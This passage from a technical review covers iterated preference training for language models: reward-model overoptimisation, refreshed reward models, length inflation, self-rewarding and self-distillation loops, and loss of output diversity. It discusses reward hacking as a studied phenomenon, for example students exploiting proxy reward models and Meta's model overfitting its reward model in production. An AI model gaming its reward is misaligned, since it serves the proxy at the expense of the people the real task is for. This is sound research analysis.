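Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the beta of the tilt. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to selections with n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and therefore a higher peak. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty didn't raise the true reward at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping early.

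These experiments covered a single round and left the effect of the number of comparisons without a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats obeys

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

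where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies even to a developer who knows every true reward. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest.

To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true preferences and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-N could reach with N up to 8,192. As the theory predicts, this peak grew linearly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, although plain log M explained 99.0%. The same form fitted exponential tilts, and it still held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

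Under this law, a developer has to double the number of comparisons to support each extra round of best-of-2. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow in step with log(pM), and each round uses about 0.69 nats, which is log 2. But the theory assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, without knowing their rewards. A developer running a loop can do better by collecting new comparisons between the current student's responses, which earlier rounds have already selected for quality.

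### Refreshing the reward model

Gao and colleagues worked out what such a loop should gain. Suppose a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each. Their formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Refreshing adds β × d × log k to the true reward. It doesn't recover the reward lost to independent noise, a loss already included in α. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up across rounds. Distances add up for repeated tilts of normally distributed rewards, but not for repeated best-of-n, where each round adds a constant to the KL divergence rather than to its square root.

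Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds. The student was Pythia-410M, an open 410-million-parameter language model, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters. In each round, the latest student wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the reward model labelled the better one. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on these labels, then used PPO to train the student against the proxy for 6,000 steps. They ran every configuration but one with eight random seeds, and that one with four.

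In the first round, the true reward collapsed to below zero after the student's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. Retraining the reward model narrowed the gap between proxy and true reward in each later round. When the student was also restarted from the original model each round, the true reward stayed positive in the fourth round even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

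The experiment trained the reward model on the latest 1,000 comparisons, a sample of 1,000 drawn from all rounds, or every comparison collected so far. Using every comparison worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By round four, though, that reward model had seen four times as much data as the other two, so its lead may come from quantity alone. The runs that used only the latest comparisons are a cleaner test of freshness, because they had 1,000 comparisons in round four, just as in round one. They still avoided the first round's collapse, so both fresh comparisons and a larger number of them seem to help.

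Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest model alone. By round four, with the 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the result of pooling the data.

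The starting point for each round made a large difference. Students that restarted from the original model each round did best. Their starting point stayed fixed while the reward model improved, so their progress from round to round came from the reward model. Students that continued from the previous round's weights overoptimised again in round two, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though the reward model had improved. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of responses these students now produced. Students that started from a point between the old and new weights improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

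### Does this carry over to distillation?

PPO moved these students much farther than distillation usually would. Reaching 200 nats would take about 290 perfect rounds of best-of-2, so Wolf and colleagues' KL thresholds don't apply to such a loop. But a small KL doesn't make distillation safe. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n both improves and overoptimises at a much lower KL than reinforcement learning does, and that the two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy reward.

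The findings about comparison data should carry over better, because a reward model must be accurate near the student's current responses whichever algorithm produced the student. It is harder to judge whether the failure to recover would carry over too. Distillation with a moving anchor always starts each round from the previous round's student, which was the worst choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. In the four-response example, D does recover, slowly, but only because a perfect student can raise the probability of a response it almost never samples.

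Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, tested a loop that combines distillation with a refreshed reward model. Their starting point is that a student's outputs become the reward model's next training data, so each update to the student also changes the future reward. Standard methods ignore this effect. Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing term and add it to the score used for selection. In its simplest form, the correction to a response's score is

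−γ × (proxy reward − true reward) × ‖gradient of the proxy reward‖²

where γ sets its strength. It counts most against responses that the proxy overrates and whose scores would change a lot if the reward model trained on them.

A small simulation suggests how retraining a reward model on new labels, which ought to correct its errors, can instead reinforce them. The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. The ordinary loop first approached the best output and then drifted away from it. This was especially likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward. Presumably such a network can fit the student's latest outputs only by becoming less accurate on others, and the student then moves toward outputs that the network scores inaccurately.

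In the language-model test, a student with 1 billion parameters wrote eight responses to a prompt in each of 500 iterations and trained on the one with the highest score. Another 1-billion-parameter model provided the preferences, and only the last layer of the reward model kept learning. A separate model then compared the finished students' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Excluding ties, the student trained with the correction won 63% of comparisons against the ordinary one, but it selected responses using the true preferences, which the ordinary loop did not have. A version that estimated the correction from successive reward models won 55%, or 242 comparisons to 201, with 374 ties. The correction helped, but these win rates do not show whether the ordinary loop fell below its starting point.

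### Longer and longer answers

Length is the best-documented case of a small bias growing over rounds. Suppose answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, and are unrelated to quality. If the reward model adds 0.2 for every extra 100 tokens, then by the Bradley-Terry formula an answer beats an equally good one that is 100 tokens shorter only 55% of the time. Each tilt raises the average length by the bias per token times the variance, divided by beta. With beta = 0.1, this is 0.002 × 10,000 / 0.1 = 200 tokens per round, so the average triples to 900 tokens after three rounds.

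DPO has the same weakness, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO made answers much longer on two human-feedback datasets, across a range of settings, and linked the problem to responses unlike those in the training data. Adding a length penalty improved length-corrected win rates by up to 15–20%.

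*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tracked the effect over three rounds. Without a length penalty, the student's answers ended up about three times as long as GPT-4's, with pointless repetition and overcomplicated reasoning. The student's raw win rate rose quickly, but its length-corrected rate finished far below it. Adding the penalty removed most of the inflation, leaving the two rates almost equal at 50.3% raw and 50.5% corrected, and the average reward of the student's samples still rose every round.

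Not every loop inflates length. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) ran several methods for three rounds on separate sets of prompts. With ordinary DPO, the length-corrected win rate rose from 33.4% to 40.0%, 42.2% and 42.4%, while the raw win rate rose from 32.4% to 38.6%, 40.7% and 40.8%. The two rates rose together, so growing length doesn't explain why progress nearly stopped in round three. POWER-DL, which is designed to resist reward hacking and changes the preference labels during training, reached length-corrected rates of 41.4%, 43.5% and 46.6%. Better answers were evidently still possible when DPO levelled off, which suggests that the training signal was at least part of the cause.

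### Do rankings resist reward hacking?

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and Sessa and colleagues suggested that this might make it harder to exploit, though they did not test the idea against a true reward. The argument is good when a reward model gives one bad response far too high a score. Suppose a response with probability 0.001 scores 10 and all others score 0. A tilt with beta = 1 raises its probability to 96% in one round, while best-of-2 can at most double it, to 0.2%.

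Repetition removes most of this protection. After ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 with a moving anchor, the same response has a probability of 64%. The developer has more time to notice the problem, but more rounds would lead to the same result. Using rankings also doesn't help when the order itself is wrong, as with C and D.

The experiments give the conjecture little support. In Gao and colleagues' tests, best-of-n overoptimised even though it used only ranks, and reinforcement learning, which used the size of the scores, eventually reached a higher peak in true reward. Aouad and colleagues found the same growth with data for best-of-n and for tilts. These studies selected responses without training a student on them, so they test distillation's target but not the errors that training adds.

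Stronger evidence supports using several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, a quarter of them deliberately mislabelled, and gave each model a different random seed. When they selected responses by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, best-of-n showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500. The plain average still overoptimised with the mislabelled data, because one model's large error can raise it. Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model avoids the mistake, and a bias in the shared comparisons, such as a preference for length, could mislead all five.

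### A failure in production

The largest recent test is Meta's loop for its AI characters, in which the students and reward models each had 70 billion parameters. Nie and colleagues report that version 12 overfitted its reward model during reinforcement learning. On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. In the public test, breadth of engagement barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

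The team had been refreshing its reward models with new human comparisons throughout, but neither this nor its checks on superficial features, including filtering comparisons by differences in length and number of emojis, prevented the failure. Afterwards the team capped the reward model's win rate for a new version over the previous one at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and engagement rose again in the next three versions. Even one perfect round of best-of-2 would exceed that cap, because the student would beat the previous model in 67% of comparisons.

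## Can the student act as its own judge?

A separate reward model goes out of date as the student's responses move away from the ones people compared to train it. If the student scores its own responses, the judge changes with every round, without new human labels. The judge might improve, since grading an answer takes many of the same skills as writing one. But it is likely to share the student's mistakes, and then nothing in the loop would correct them.

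### The first self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built the loop that most later work starts from. They trained the first model, M1, by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A model wrote the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked responses in the same order as people had.

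M1 then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded them out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It graded each response three times, and the average was the reward. Training M1 with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt produced M2, and repeating the process with M2 produced M3. Of the paper's three iterations, only the last two used the model's own judgements.

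| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Pairs ranked as people ranked them (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| GSM8k (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Average response length, relative to M1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The third row is the most surprising because the model became a better judge without further grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is a form of instruction following, so it improves as the model gets better at following instructions. But the gains are small, and most of the model's skill as a judge came from people. Before it saw the grading examples, it agreed with human rankings on only 65.1% of pairs.

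Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer responses may explain part of the rise in win rate. They also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and found that later models had a larger lead over a baseline. The models improved little at mathematics and reasoning, which the researchers take as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

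The loop relied on outside models more than its name suggests. A separate chat model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when to stop each round of training. The model's agreement with people also depended on the wording of the grading prompt. Before the model was trained on the grading examples, agreement was 65.1% with the original prompt and 26.6% with one that had a different five-point scale.

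### When the best and worst responses grow alike

In a self-rewarding loop, the chosen and rejected responses for DPO both come from the current student, so as the student improves, the rejected responses improve too. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-round run of the loop on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o-mini grading the pairs. The gap in scores between chosen and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

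They trace the problem to the gradient of the DPO loss, which is proportional to

σ(−m) × [∇ log student(y⁺) − ∇ log student(y⁻)]

They prove that the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses, so it shrinks to zero as the responses become the same. A small gradient need not stop training, because common optimisers rescale it. Unreliable labels may matter more. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 gives the right label 73% of the time, but a gap of one ninth does so only 53% of the time, so the optimiser would be rescaling mostly noise.

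Their remedy takes rejected responses from the past and chosen responses from the future:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses to every prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen.
2. DPO trains a temporary "future" model on pairs that contrast the current model's best response with the worst response from either model.
3. The future model writes seven more responses. If the current model grades the best of these above the chosen response, it takes that response's place.
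4. DPO trains the current model on the upgraded pairs.

Each round trains two models, so the table compares two of these rounds with four ordinary ones. It gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rate before the first round was 5.96%.

| Training on the student's own judgements | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the top-graded response | 6.71 | 7.33 | 6.96 | 5.59 |
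| Ordinary self-rewarding | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 |
| With the past model only | 11.61 | 19.69 | 27.20 | 29.06 |
| With past and future models | 19.07 | 29.44 | – | – |

The simplest form of self-judged distillation, shown in the first row, finished below its starting point. The past model alone accounts for nearly all of the final improvement over ordinary self-rewarding. Most of the advantage remains after correcting for length, at 27.9% against 19.9%. On Llama 3.1 70B, however, the raw win rate was only 33.7% against 32.9%. GPT-4o judged all these comparisons, and no people checked its judgments.

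Using the initial model's responses also changes what the model learns from the pairs. In later rounds, the chosen response comes from a recent model and the rejected one presumably comes more and more often from the initial model. As in PBSD, training then rewards whatever distinguishes the recent model's responses from the initial model's, including any flaws the recent model has acquired.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) took its rejected responses from about 11,000 real conversations in which a user was dissatisfied with ChatGPT's reply. It paired each of those replies with a new one that the student wrote after seeing the complaint. Over two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's win rate rose from 42.7% to 43.9% and then 46.6%. When the student also wrote the rejected responses, its win rate fell to 40.4% and then 35.8%. A 14-billion-parameter student trained with the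 real complaints improved less steadily, rising from 40.3% to 48.6% and then slipping to 45.3%.

### When successive judges disagree

Smaller models are poor judges of their own work. *CREAM* (Wang, He et al., 2024) found that models of about 7 billion parameters got worse from the first round when they were prompted to grade their own responses. It therefore used the reward implicit in DPO, log(current(y)/initial(y)), which ranks a response highly if training has already made it more likely.

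They then compared how each model and its predecessor ranked the same five responses. In the ordinary loop, the two models ordered only 39% of pairs the same way after one round and 46% after two, both worse than chance. Labels this unstable can hardly reflect real differences in quality.

CREAM uses the agreement between successive models to decide how far to trust the labels. If C is the share of pairs that both models rank alike, the loss for each pair is

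loss = −C × log σ(m) − (1 − C) × log σ(−m)

The loss is lowest when σ(m) = C. With C = 0.73, training widens the margin m only until it reaches 1.0, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it without limit. The method averages C over all prompts, so every pair in a round gets the same C. This is cruder than the original idea of learning less from pairs of nearly equal quality.

The next table shows the average accuracy of Llama-3 on five reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, starting from 80.24%.

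| Loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

CREAM gained about three points and then lost one, while the ordinary loop collapsed. Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two ordinary rounds but reached 50.5% with CREAM. With an external reward model as judge, it reached 59.4%. That judge also had access to the benchmarks' answer labels for the training questions, so the figure is an upper limit. But the student always trained on its own responses, so the nine-point gap between CREAM and the external judge suggests that Llama-2 could write much better answers than it could recognise.

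With CREAM, successive models agreed on 73% and then 92% of pairs, but models can agree and still be wrong. If both models always preferred the longer answer, they would agree every time, and CREAM would treat their rankings as fully reliable. The method can reduce the effect of random errors, but it can't detect a bias that both models share. Wang, He and colleagues report that even CREAM's models ranked no more than 70% of pairs correctly.

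Other successors try to improve the judge. In Meta-Rewarding, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, the model also grades its own judgments and trains on the results. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge mathematical solutions step by step, because the original method did poorly on mathematics.

### What a model can learn from its own judgement

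A student that judges itself has no extra information, unlike the better-informed teacher in self-distillation, and self-training can't create information the model lacks. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the gains from self-training as sharpening, which moves probability toward responses the model already rates highly. Sharpening helps if the model is better at judging responses than at producing them.

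There is a computational reason to expect such a gap. Suppose a model begins its response with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each complete response has probability 0.06. After "No" it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that response has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, starts with "Yes" and ends with a response one-sixth as likely as the best one. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but Huang and colleagues show that finding the most likely response can be intractable. Best-of-N does part of that search.

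How good must the judge be? Suppose the student answers correctly with probability p. When one of two samples is right and the other wrong, the judge picks the right one with probability a. After a perfect round of best-of-2, the probability of a correct answer is

p + p × (1 − p) × (2a − 1)

The round helps only if a is above one half. A student that is right half the time would improve to 60% with a judge that is right on 70% of mixed pairs. A student that is right 90% of the time gains nothing if it can't tell its own mistakes from its correct answers. If a stays below one half on some question, repeated rounds eventually eliminate the right answer.

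Huang and colleagues tested a simple judge, the model's own log-probability for the whole response. Picking the most probable of 50 samples always beat a single random sample and often beat greedy decoding. They then distilled the selected responses into students for four promising combinations of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19.2% on competition mathematics and 12.5% on logic puzzles, but by only 1.8% on GSM8k. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by 8.9% on competition mathematics. These are relative increases at the best checkpoint of each run, so they probably overstate the benefit somewhat.

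Selection sometimes made accuracy worse. Llama 3.2 3B's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8k, selection favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning, because every extra token lowers a response's probability. Yet for almost all the models, nearly every question had at least one correct answer among the 50 samples, so the judge was the limiting factor, as it was with Llama-2.

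### Does the loop converge to good answers?

Shi Fu and colleagues extend this analysis to many rounds in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. The reward is again the model's log-probability for a response, but each round recalculates it with the current model. Their central quantity is a condition number:

κ = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's most likely response)

κ equals 1 when the model puts all its probability on a single response to each prompt, and it is large when the model spreads its probability widely. If every token in a 100-token response has probability 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about one in 38,000. If the most likely response to every prompt had this probability, κ would be about 38,000.

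Fu and colleagues first prove that a single update can fail. In the hardest cases, the share of prompts on which the new model gives its own favourite response a probability of one half or less is at least of order √(κ₀/n). Here κ₀ is the starting model's condition number and n is the number of training pairs. For T rounds, they prove that the share of prompts on which this probability is 1 − δ or less is at most of order

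(1 / (γ × δ × √n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(n × c))^((T − 1)/2)]

Both results omit logarithmic factors and the size of the model class. The constant c is the lowest probability that any of the models gives to its most likely response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. Since the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, they conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start.

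The proof assumes that c and γ are above zero, that the model class contains the exact solution of each round, and that the KL penalty is weak. Fu and colleagues also prove a version for a simple class of linear models and leave full transformers as an open problem. They defend their choice of reward by citing experiments in which raw log-probabilities outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

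The paper's use of β needs care. Its stated objective multiplies the KL divergence by 1/β, but its training loss and its proof treat β itself as the weight. Writing b for the weight of the penalty avoids the ambiguity. The exact update is then

next(y) ∝ current(y)^(1 + 1/b)

Suppose b = 1 and a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.60 and the right one with probability 0.40. Each round squares both probabilities and renormalises them, so the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 over three rounds. The condition number falls from 1.67 to 1.04, which counts as success by the theorem's measure. In the four-response example, the most common response, A, is also the worst. Its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.91 over three rounds, and the mean true reward falls from 1.00 to 0.10.

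This loop also sharpens the model faster than repeated tilts with a fixed reward, because each round computes its reward from an already sharper model. After three rounds the total exponent is 8, compared with 4 if every round used the starting model's log-probability as the reward. The theorem requires a much stronger tilt, with b no larger than about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, the exponent is then at least about 101, and a single perfect round makes the wrong answer practically certain.

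The theorem therefore bounds the final model's confidence in its own favourite response, and human preference doesn't appear in it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this for the early rounds, which they describe as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They say that efficient statistical learning follows once the model has stabilised, but they bound the same quantity in both stages.

The claim about overcoming a poor start is also weaker than it looks, even as a claim about confidence. The definition of c covers every round, including the starting model, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The first term in the bracket, which never shrinks, is therefore at least as large as √κ₀, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. For the model with 100-token responses and n = 10,000, 1/√(n × c) is at least 1.9, even before dividing by γ and δ. The bound limits a share of prompts, which can't exceed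 1 anyway, so a value this high doesn't restrict it.

Becoming more confident can nonetheless improve a benchmark score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each, and gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on 70 of them and 0.4 on the other 30. Its expected accuracy on random samples starts at 54% and rises to 58%, 63% and 68% over three rounds with b = 1. The ceiling is 70%, which greedy decoding would have scored from the start. A developer would see steady gains followed by a plateau, the pattern that Fu and colleagues cite as support for their theory. But on the other 30 questions, the model would be growing more confident in the wrong answer.

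### Self-training without a judge

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) simply trained models on their own text. In each of three rounds, OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters generated a billion tokens and continued pre-training on them. The models wrote either with no prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. Average scores on six benchmarks fell in every case, from 59.9 to 58.4–59.0 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to 63.1–63.6 for the larger one.

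Training for one round on the same amount of real text raised the smaller model's score to at least 60.6 and left the larger model's roughly unchanged, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the losses. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains in successful self-improvement probably come from the human-designed pipeline around the model. Their experiment can't establish this, since it had no instructions, preference pairs or grading. But the conclusion fits the first self-rewarding loop, which depended on human-checked grading examples, a carefully worded scale and another company's model to compare checkpoints.

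One of their tests included a crude form of self-judgement. The 7-billion-parameter model generated three times as much text as it needed, and the researchers sorted the text by how predictable it was to the model. After one round, training on the most predictable third gave an average score of 59.8, the middle third 59.9 and the least predictable third 59.5. Training without sorting gave 59.5, and even the best third only returned the model to its starting score.

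## Why does diversity fall, and must it?

Selection can improve a student only while its samples differ, but repeated rounds tend to make them more alike. In the four-response example, selection removes A because it is the worst response. A small sample may by chance contain no D, so the student has no examples of D to learn from. And when two responses are equally good, the training method may still favour the more common one.

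The loop is meant to remove bad responses, so some loss of diversity is unavoidable. Drawing more samples reduces the losses that happen by chance, and the bias toward common responses depends on the training objective and the sampling rule.

### What researchers count

The simplest measure of diversity is the chance that two responses to the same prompt differ. It equals 1 − Σ p(y)², which is 0.70 in the example. Long responses almost never match word for word, so researchers compare their content. A common method uses a neural network to turn each response into a vector, then averages the distances between the vectors. The Vendi score uses the similarities between responses to calculate an effective number of different responses. For sixteen responses, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they are all unrelated.

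For tasks with a correct answer, researchers often measure pass@k, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. A model with a 50% chance of solving each question scores 50% at pass@1 and almost 100% at pass@16. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 50% on both.

Measures of varied wording can rise even as a model's outputs become more alike in content. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open family of models, through each stage of their training. On story prompts, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the version trained to reason, while the average distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

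A developer could report either a loss or a gain in diversity from the same text, depending on how they measure vocabulary. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on its own text for nine rounds. In 13,000-word samples, the number of different words fell by 24%. But diversity rose by another measure, as the chance that two randomly chosen words matched fell by nearly half because the most common words made up a smaller share of the text.

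### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF made models' outputs less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. That comparison doesn't show whether the missing responses were worth keeping. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on six tasks with checkable answers, then measured diversity among all the responses and among only the correct ones.

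How much of the lost diversity came from eliminating wrong answers depended on the task. On instructions with format constraints, 83% of the loss remained among correct responses, so most of it was real narrowing. The figure was 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another, where nearly all the lost diversity came from wrong programs.

They also measured how much diversity each training stage removed. The table gives changes in the average distance between responses across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

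| Olmo 3 version | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss came before any preference training. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models, while Instruct's demonstrations came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise against using one or two teachers when diversity matters. The versions differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. But the finding is worrying for repeated distillation, where the only teacher is usually the previous student.

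RL-Zero was trained without the demonstrations and kept nearly all its diversity, but it was much less reliable. Its variants solved 50–61% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think, so much of that diversity presumably consisted of different wrong answers.

*IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a system that suggests opening messages to chatbot users, and reports a similar trade-off over successive updates. The latest ranking model scored suggestions from versions trained on more recent user data as more useful, but the suggestions gradually became less diverse. The ranking model also helps choose the training data, so its score can't establish how much of this narrowing users would have wanted.

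### Losing rare responses by chance

A response with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 draws. If it doesn't appear and the student only copies the sample, neither that student nor any later one will ever give that response.

The average loss is easy to calculate for a student that copies the frequencies in n samples exactly. Two draws from this student go back to the same original sample with probability 1/n, in which case they must match. Otherwise, they go back to two independent draws from the previous model. Hence, on average,

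chance that two draws differ after the round = (1 − 1/n) × chance before the round

Srivastava credits this rate to Seddik and colleagues, who derived it in 2024. With n = 50 samples per prompt, the chance falls to 67% of its original value after 20 rounds, or from 0.70 to 0.47 in the four-response example. With n = 8, the same drop takes three rounds.

This process favours no response, so each keeps the same probability on average. But in any single run, some become more common by chance and others vanish, until only one remains. In the example, A would be the one left in 40% of runs. Population geneticists use the same mathematics to describe how small populations lose gene variants.

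Machine-learning researchers call this kind of diversity loss model collapse, a term that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues popularised. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) summarises their account: when each model trains on the output of the last, rare responses disappear first, and the models then converge on a single type of output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later showed that the error stays bounded if developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data.

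Unlike this form of model collapse, preference distillation involves selection, which protects a rare response if it is the best one, because best-of-2 nearly doubles its probability in each round. A response that starts with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 draws in the first round. That chance falls to 14% when its probability reaches 0.002, and to 2% at 0.004. The response is therefore most likely to be lost in the first rounds, so a developer with a limited budget should draw the most samples then.

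Real student models don't copy frequencies separately for each prompt, so the formula is a poor guide to how fast diversity falls. A network can learn an uncommon approach from one prompt and use it on another. It can also become noisier as it trains, as the flatter word frequencies in Srivastava's experiment suggest.

Some of the fast collapses in earlier experiments may have come from reusing a random seed. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced one collapse to how vLLM, a popular program for running language models, handles seeds. If a developer sets one seed for a batch, vLLM uses the same random draws for every prompt in it. Reusing that seed in the next round repeats the draws, which again favour the same words in the same positions, and the student has just learned to make those words more likely.

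In StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 over three rounds. The share ended at 0.95 when Liu and Han changed the seed each round, and stayed above 0.99 when they gave each request its own seed. Even with separate seeds, which take one line of code to set, three of eight models became incoherent within three rounds while their diversity scores stayed high.

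### Favouring the typical answer

Perfect selection preserves the relative probabilities of responses with equal rewards, but exact ties are rare in practice. In an example from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, but a model trained with RLHF would still use one of them nearly every time.

Repeated rounds can turn a slight preference into a nearly fixed choice. If people choose the first of two synonyms in 55% of comparisons, the formulas above give it a reward that is higher by log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Starting from equal probabilities, a tilt with beta = 0.1 raises the first synonym to 88%, and a second round raises it to 98%.

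On-policy self-distillation can favour one response even when a checker scores both as correct. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied teachers that see a sampled correct answer in their prompt. Write c for that answer, ref for the reference model and b for the weight of the penalty. The student minimises

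average over c of KL(student ‖ ref given c) + b × KL(student ‖ ref)

Writing out both divergences gives

(1 + b) × Σ student(y) × log student(y) − Σ student(y) × [average over c of log ref(y | c) + b × log ref(y)]

To find the minimum, we set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to one:

log student(y) = [average over c of log ref(y | c) + b × log ref(y)] / (1 + b) + constant

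Now define i(y; c) = log(ref(y | c) / ref(y)). This is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the sampled answer, and it measures how much more likely y becomes once the model has seen c. Substituting it gives

student(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(average of i(y; c) / (1 + b))

The mutual information replaces the reward used in the ordinary tilt. A checker gives two correct responses the same reward, so ideal reward training preserves the ratio of their probabilities. With mutual information, that ratio changes whenever the sampled answers support one response more than the other.

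Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra twice as often as by geometry, and both solutions are correct. Two thirds of the sampled answers then use algebra. Suppose also that seeing a solution multiplies the teacher's odds of using that approach over the other by four. The average difference in mutual information is (2/3 − 1/3) × log 4 = 0.46, so with b = 0 the ratio of algebra to geometry rises from 2 to 2 × exp(0.46) = 3.2. If each student becomes the next teacher and supplies the next sampled answers, the ratio rises to 6.5 in the second round and 18 in the third. Geometry's share of the correct solutions falls from one in three to about one in nineteen.

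The theorem assumes a fixed teacher, and under it diversity can narrow but doesn't have to. If the sampled answers supported both approaches equally, the ratio wouldn't change.

### How self-distilled students perform over many attempts

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the prediction on a puzzle with several correct solutions, in which the model has to find a path through a graph from a start node to a target. Each path passes through words from one category, such as birds or fruits, so counting the categories shows how many strategies the model uses. In the training graphs, some correct paths had 11 nodes and others had 15, which biased the model toward learning only the short ones.

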